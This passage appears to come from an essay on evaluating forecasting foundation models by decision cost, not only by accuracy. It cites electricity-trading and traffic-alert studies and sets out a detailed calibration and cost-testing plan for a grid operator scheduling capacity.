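Judging forecasts by the decision they serve also changed which model ranked first in electricity trading. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, compared nine foundation-model variants with two specialised methods on German, Polish and Spanish prices from 2021 to 2025. Only the TabPFN models beat both specialised methods on every statistical measure in all three markets. When the forecasts were used to run a battery, buying power at low prices and selling it at high ones, TabPFN earned the most with riskier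 strategies, but a specialised neural network earned the most for owners who tolerate little risk.

Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, warns against reading too much into such reversals. Kim found a clear one in hourly traffic alerts, where the most accurate forecaster reacted quickly to every change. Once switching alerts on and off carried a penalty, a smoother forecaster did better in all 100 runs. But Kim also audited 362 other comparisons. In 155 of them, the most accurate forecaster was not the one that led to the best decisions, and none of these cases passed all of Kim's checks. In 59 of the 155, the differences were ties, were statistically uncertain, or did not recur often enough. Kim excludes the other 96 because the winners differed even without a switching penalty, so the reversal cannot be attributed to switching. An operator choosing a model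 would still want to know about those 96, so the audit is better evidence for demanding enough data than for thinking that reversals are rare.

### An evaluation plan for a grid operator

Suppose an operator schedules capacity at midnight for each of the next 24 hours. A surplus megawatt costs 20 euros an hour and a missing one costs 380, so the operator needs the 0.95 quantile. The operator therefore can't use TimesFM-3 without adding a tail to the model's forecasts.

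The test data should come from after the model's training cutoff. As of December 2026, Chronos-2 has been public for more than a year, which leaves 365 days for testing, while t0-beta has been public for about three months. The test has to use the weather forecasts and load readings available each midnight. A separate run on older years covers more holidays and heat waves, but the model may have seen some of that data in training.

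The baselines are the operator's existing forecast and at least two models trained on the full local record, such as LightGBM and a transformer, with settings tuned on data from before the test year. In the Texas study, Za'ter and Hodge found that a locally trained transformer used weather data better than a foundation model and held its accuracy better up to 24 hours ahead, so a weak baseline could make a foundation model look better than it is. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark for European power markets, similarly compares foundation models with the forecasts that grid operators published before the market's deadline, and counts only cases that both forecast.

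The operator then writes down the limits before running any model.

| Check | Limit | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over 365 days | At least 5% below the best baseline, with a 95% interval for the saving that excludes zero | Keep the existing forecast |
| Demand above the quantile at 18:00, the tightest hour | On 11 to 26 days, without clustering | Recalibrate and test on new data |
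| The same at every other hour | On at most 36 days | Use the baseline for that hour |
| The same at 18:00 on 12 public holidays | On at most 2 days | Use the baseline on holidays |
| Days with a shortage in any hour | Observed share within 5 percentage points of the average stated probability | Do not use the model for whole-day questions |
| Simulated cold surge with the latest six hours of readings missing | No shortage larger than the emergency reserve | Switch to the existing forecast whenever readings are missing |

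The sample size determines most of these numbers. Over 365 days, a correct 0.95 quantile would have about 18 exceedances, and Kupiec's test rejects at ten or fewer and at 27 or more. The test would detect a true exceedance rate of 10% about 96% of the time, but a rate of 7.5% only a little more than half the time. The limit of 36 days for the other hours is looser because the operator checks many hours at once. If all 24 hours are calibrated, the chance that any of them breaks the limit is about one in a thousand.

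The test is weakest on holidays because there are only 12 of them. A calibrated model would have three or more exceedances only 2% of the time, but a model with a true exceedance rate of 20% would still have fewer than three, and so pass, more than half the time. Including holidays from the older years helps, even with some leakage.

The cost check needs many days too. If the best baseline costs 100,000 euros a day and the daily cost difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 30,000 euros, it takes about 140 independent days to distinguish a 5% saving from chance. Cold spells make neighbouring days similar, so more days are needed in practice. The operator should therefore calculate the interval by resampling whole weeks.

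The sensible limit for the stress test is what the reserve can absorb, rather than the 5% rate. Every case in the test contains a surge, so even an ideal forecast could exceed that rate.

Kim's protocol is *fail-closed*, meaning that an unclear result never counts as a pass. An operator can apply the same principle to adoption by keeping the existing forecast when the data cannot settle a check. An operator who adjusts the limits after seeing the results can make almost any model pass, so it helps to fix them early. *Foundation or Formula?* is a precedent for this, since its protocol was final before it produced any forecast and it lists every later departure.

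The operator would keep checking the model after adoption and return to the old forecast if a quarter had ten or more exceedances at 18:00. A calibrated model would trigger this return by chance about once in 17 years, while a model whose exceedance rate had risen to 15% would trigger it in nearly nine out of ten quarters.

### Cost and comparability

One objection is that such an evaluation is expensive, and a small utility may have no statistician to run it. Another is that if every operator uses different costs, regimes and limits, the results cannot be compared and a developer cannot tell which model is better overall.

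Computing is a small part of the work. Kaas and colleagues used Chronos-2 to produce a year of forecasts for all 200 feeders in under 25 minutes on a modest GPU. Most of the work is assembling old weather forecasts, tuning the baselines and agreeing on what a shortage costs. An operator needs much of this anyway to set its reserves. An operator with few staff could keep just the cost comparison and the count of exceedances by hour, which need only the past forecasts and the outcomes.

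Using their own measures makes operators' results harder to compare, but they can limit this problem by also reporting MASE and WQL. Publishing the predicted quantiles and outcomes would help more, because another operator could then calculate the cost at a different ratio without running the models again. Shared tests with realistic rules, such as EnergyBench, can narrow the choice, but operators still need a local test because a ranking at a ratio of 9 to 1 may not hold at 99 to 1, and only the operator knows which ratio applies.
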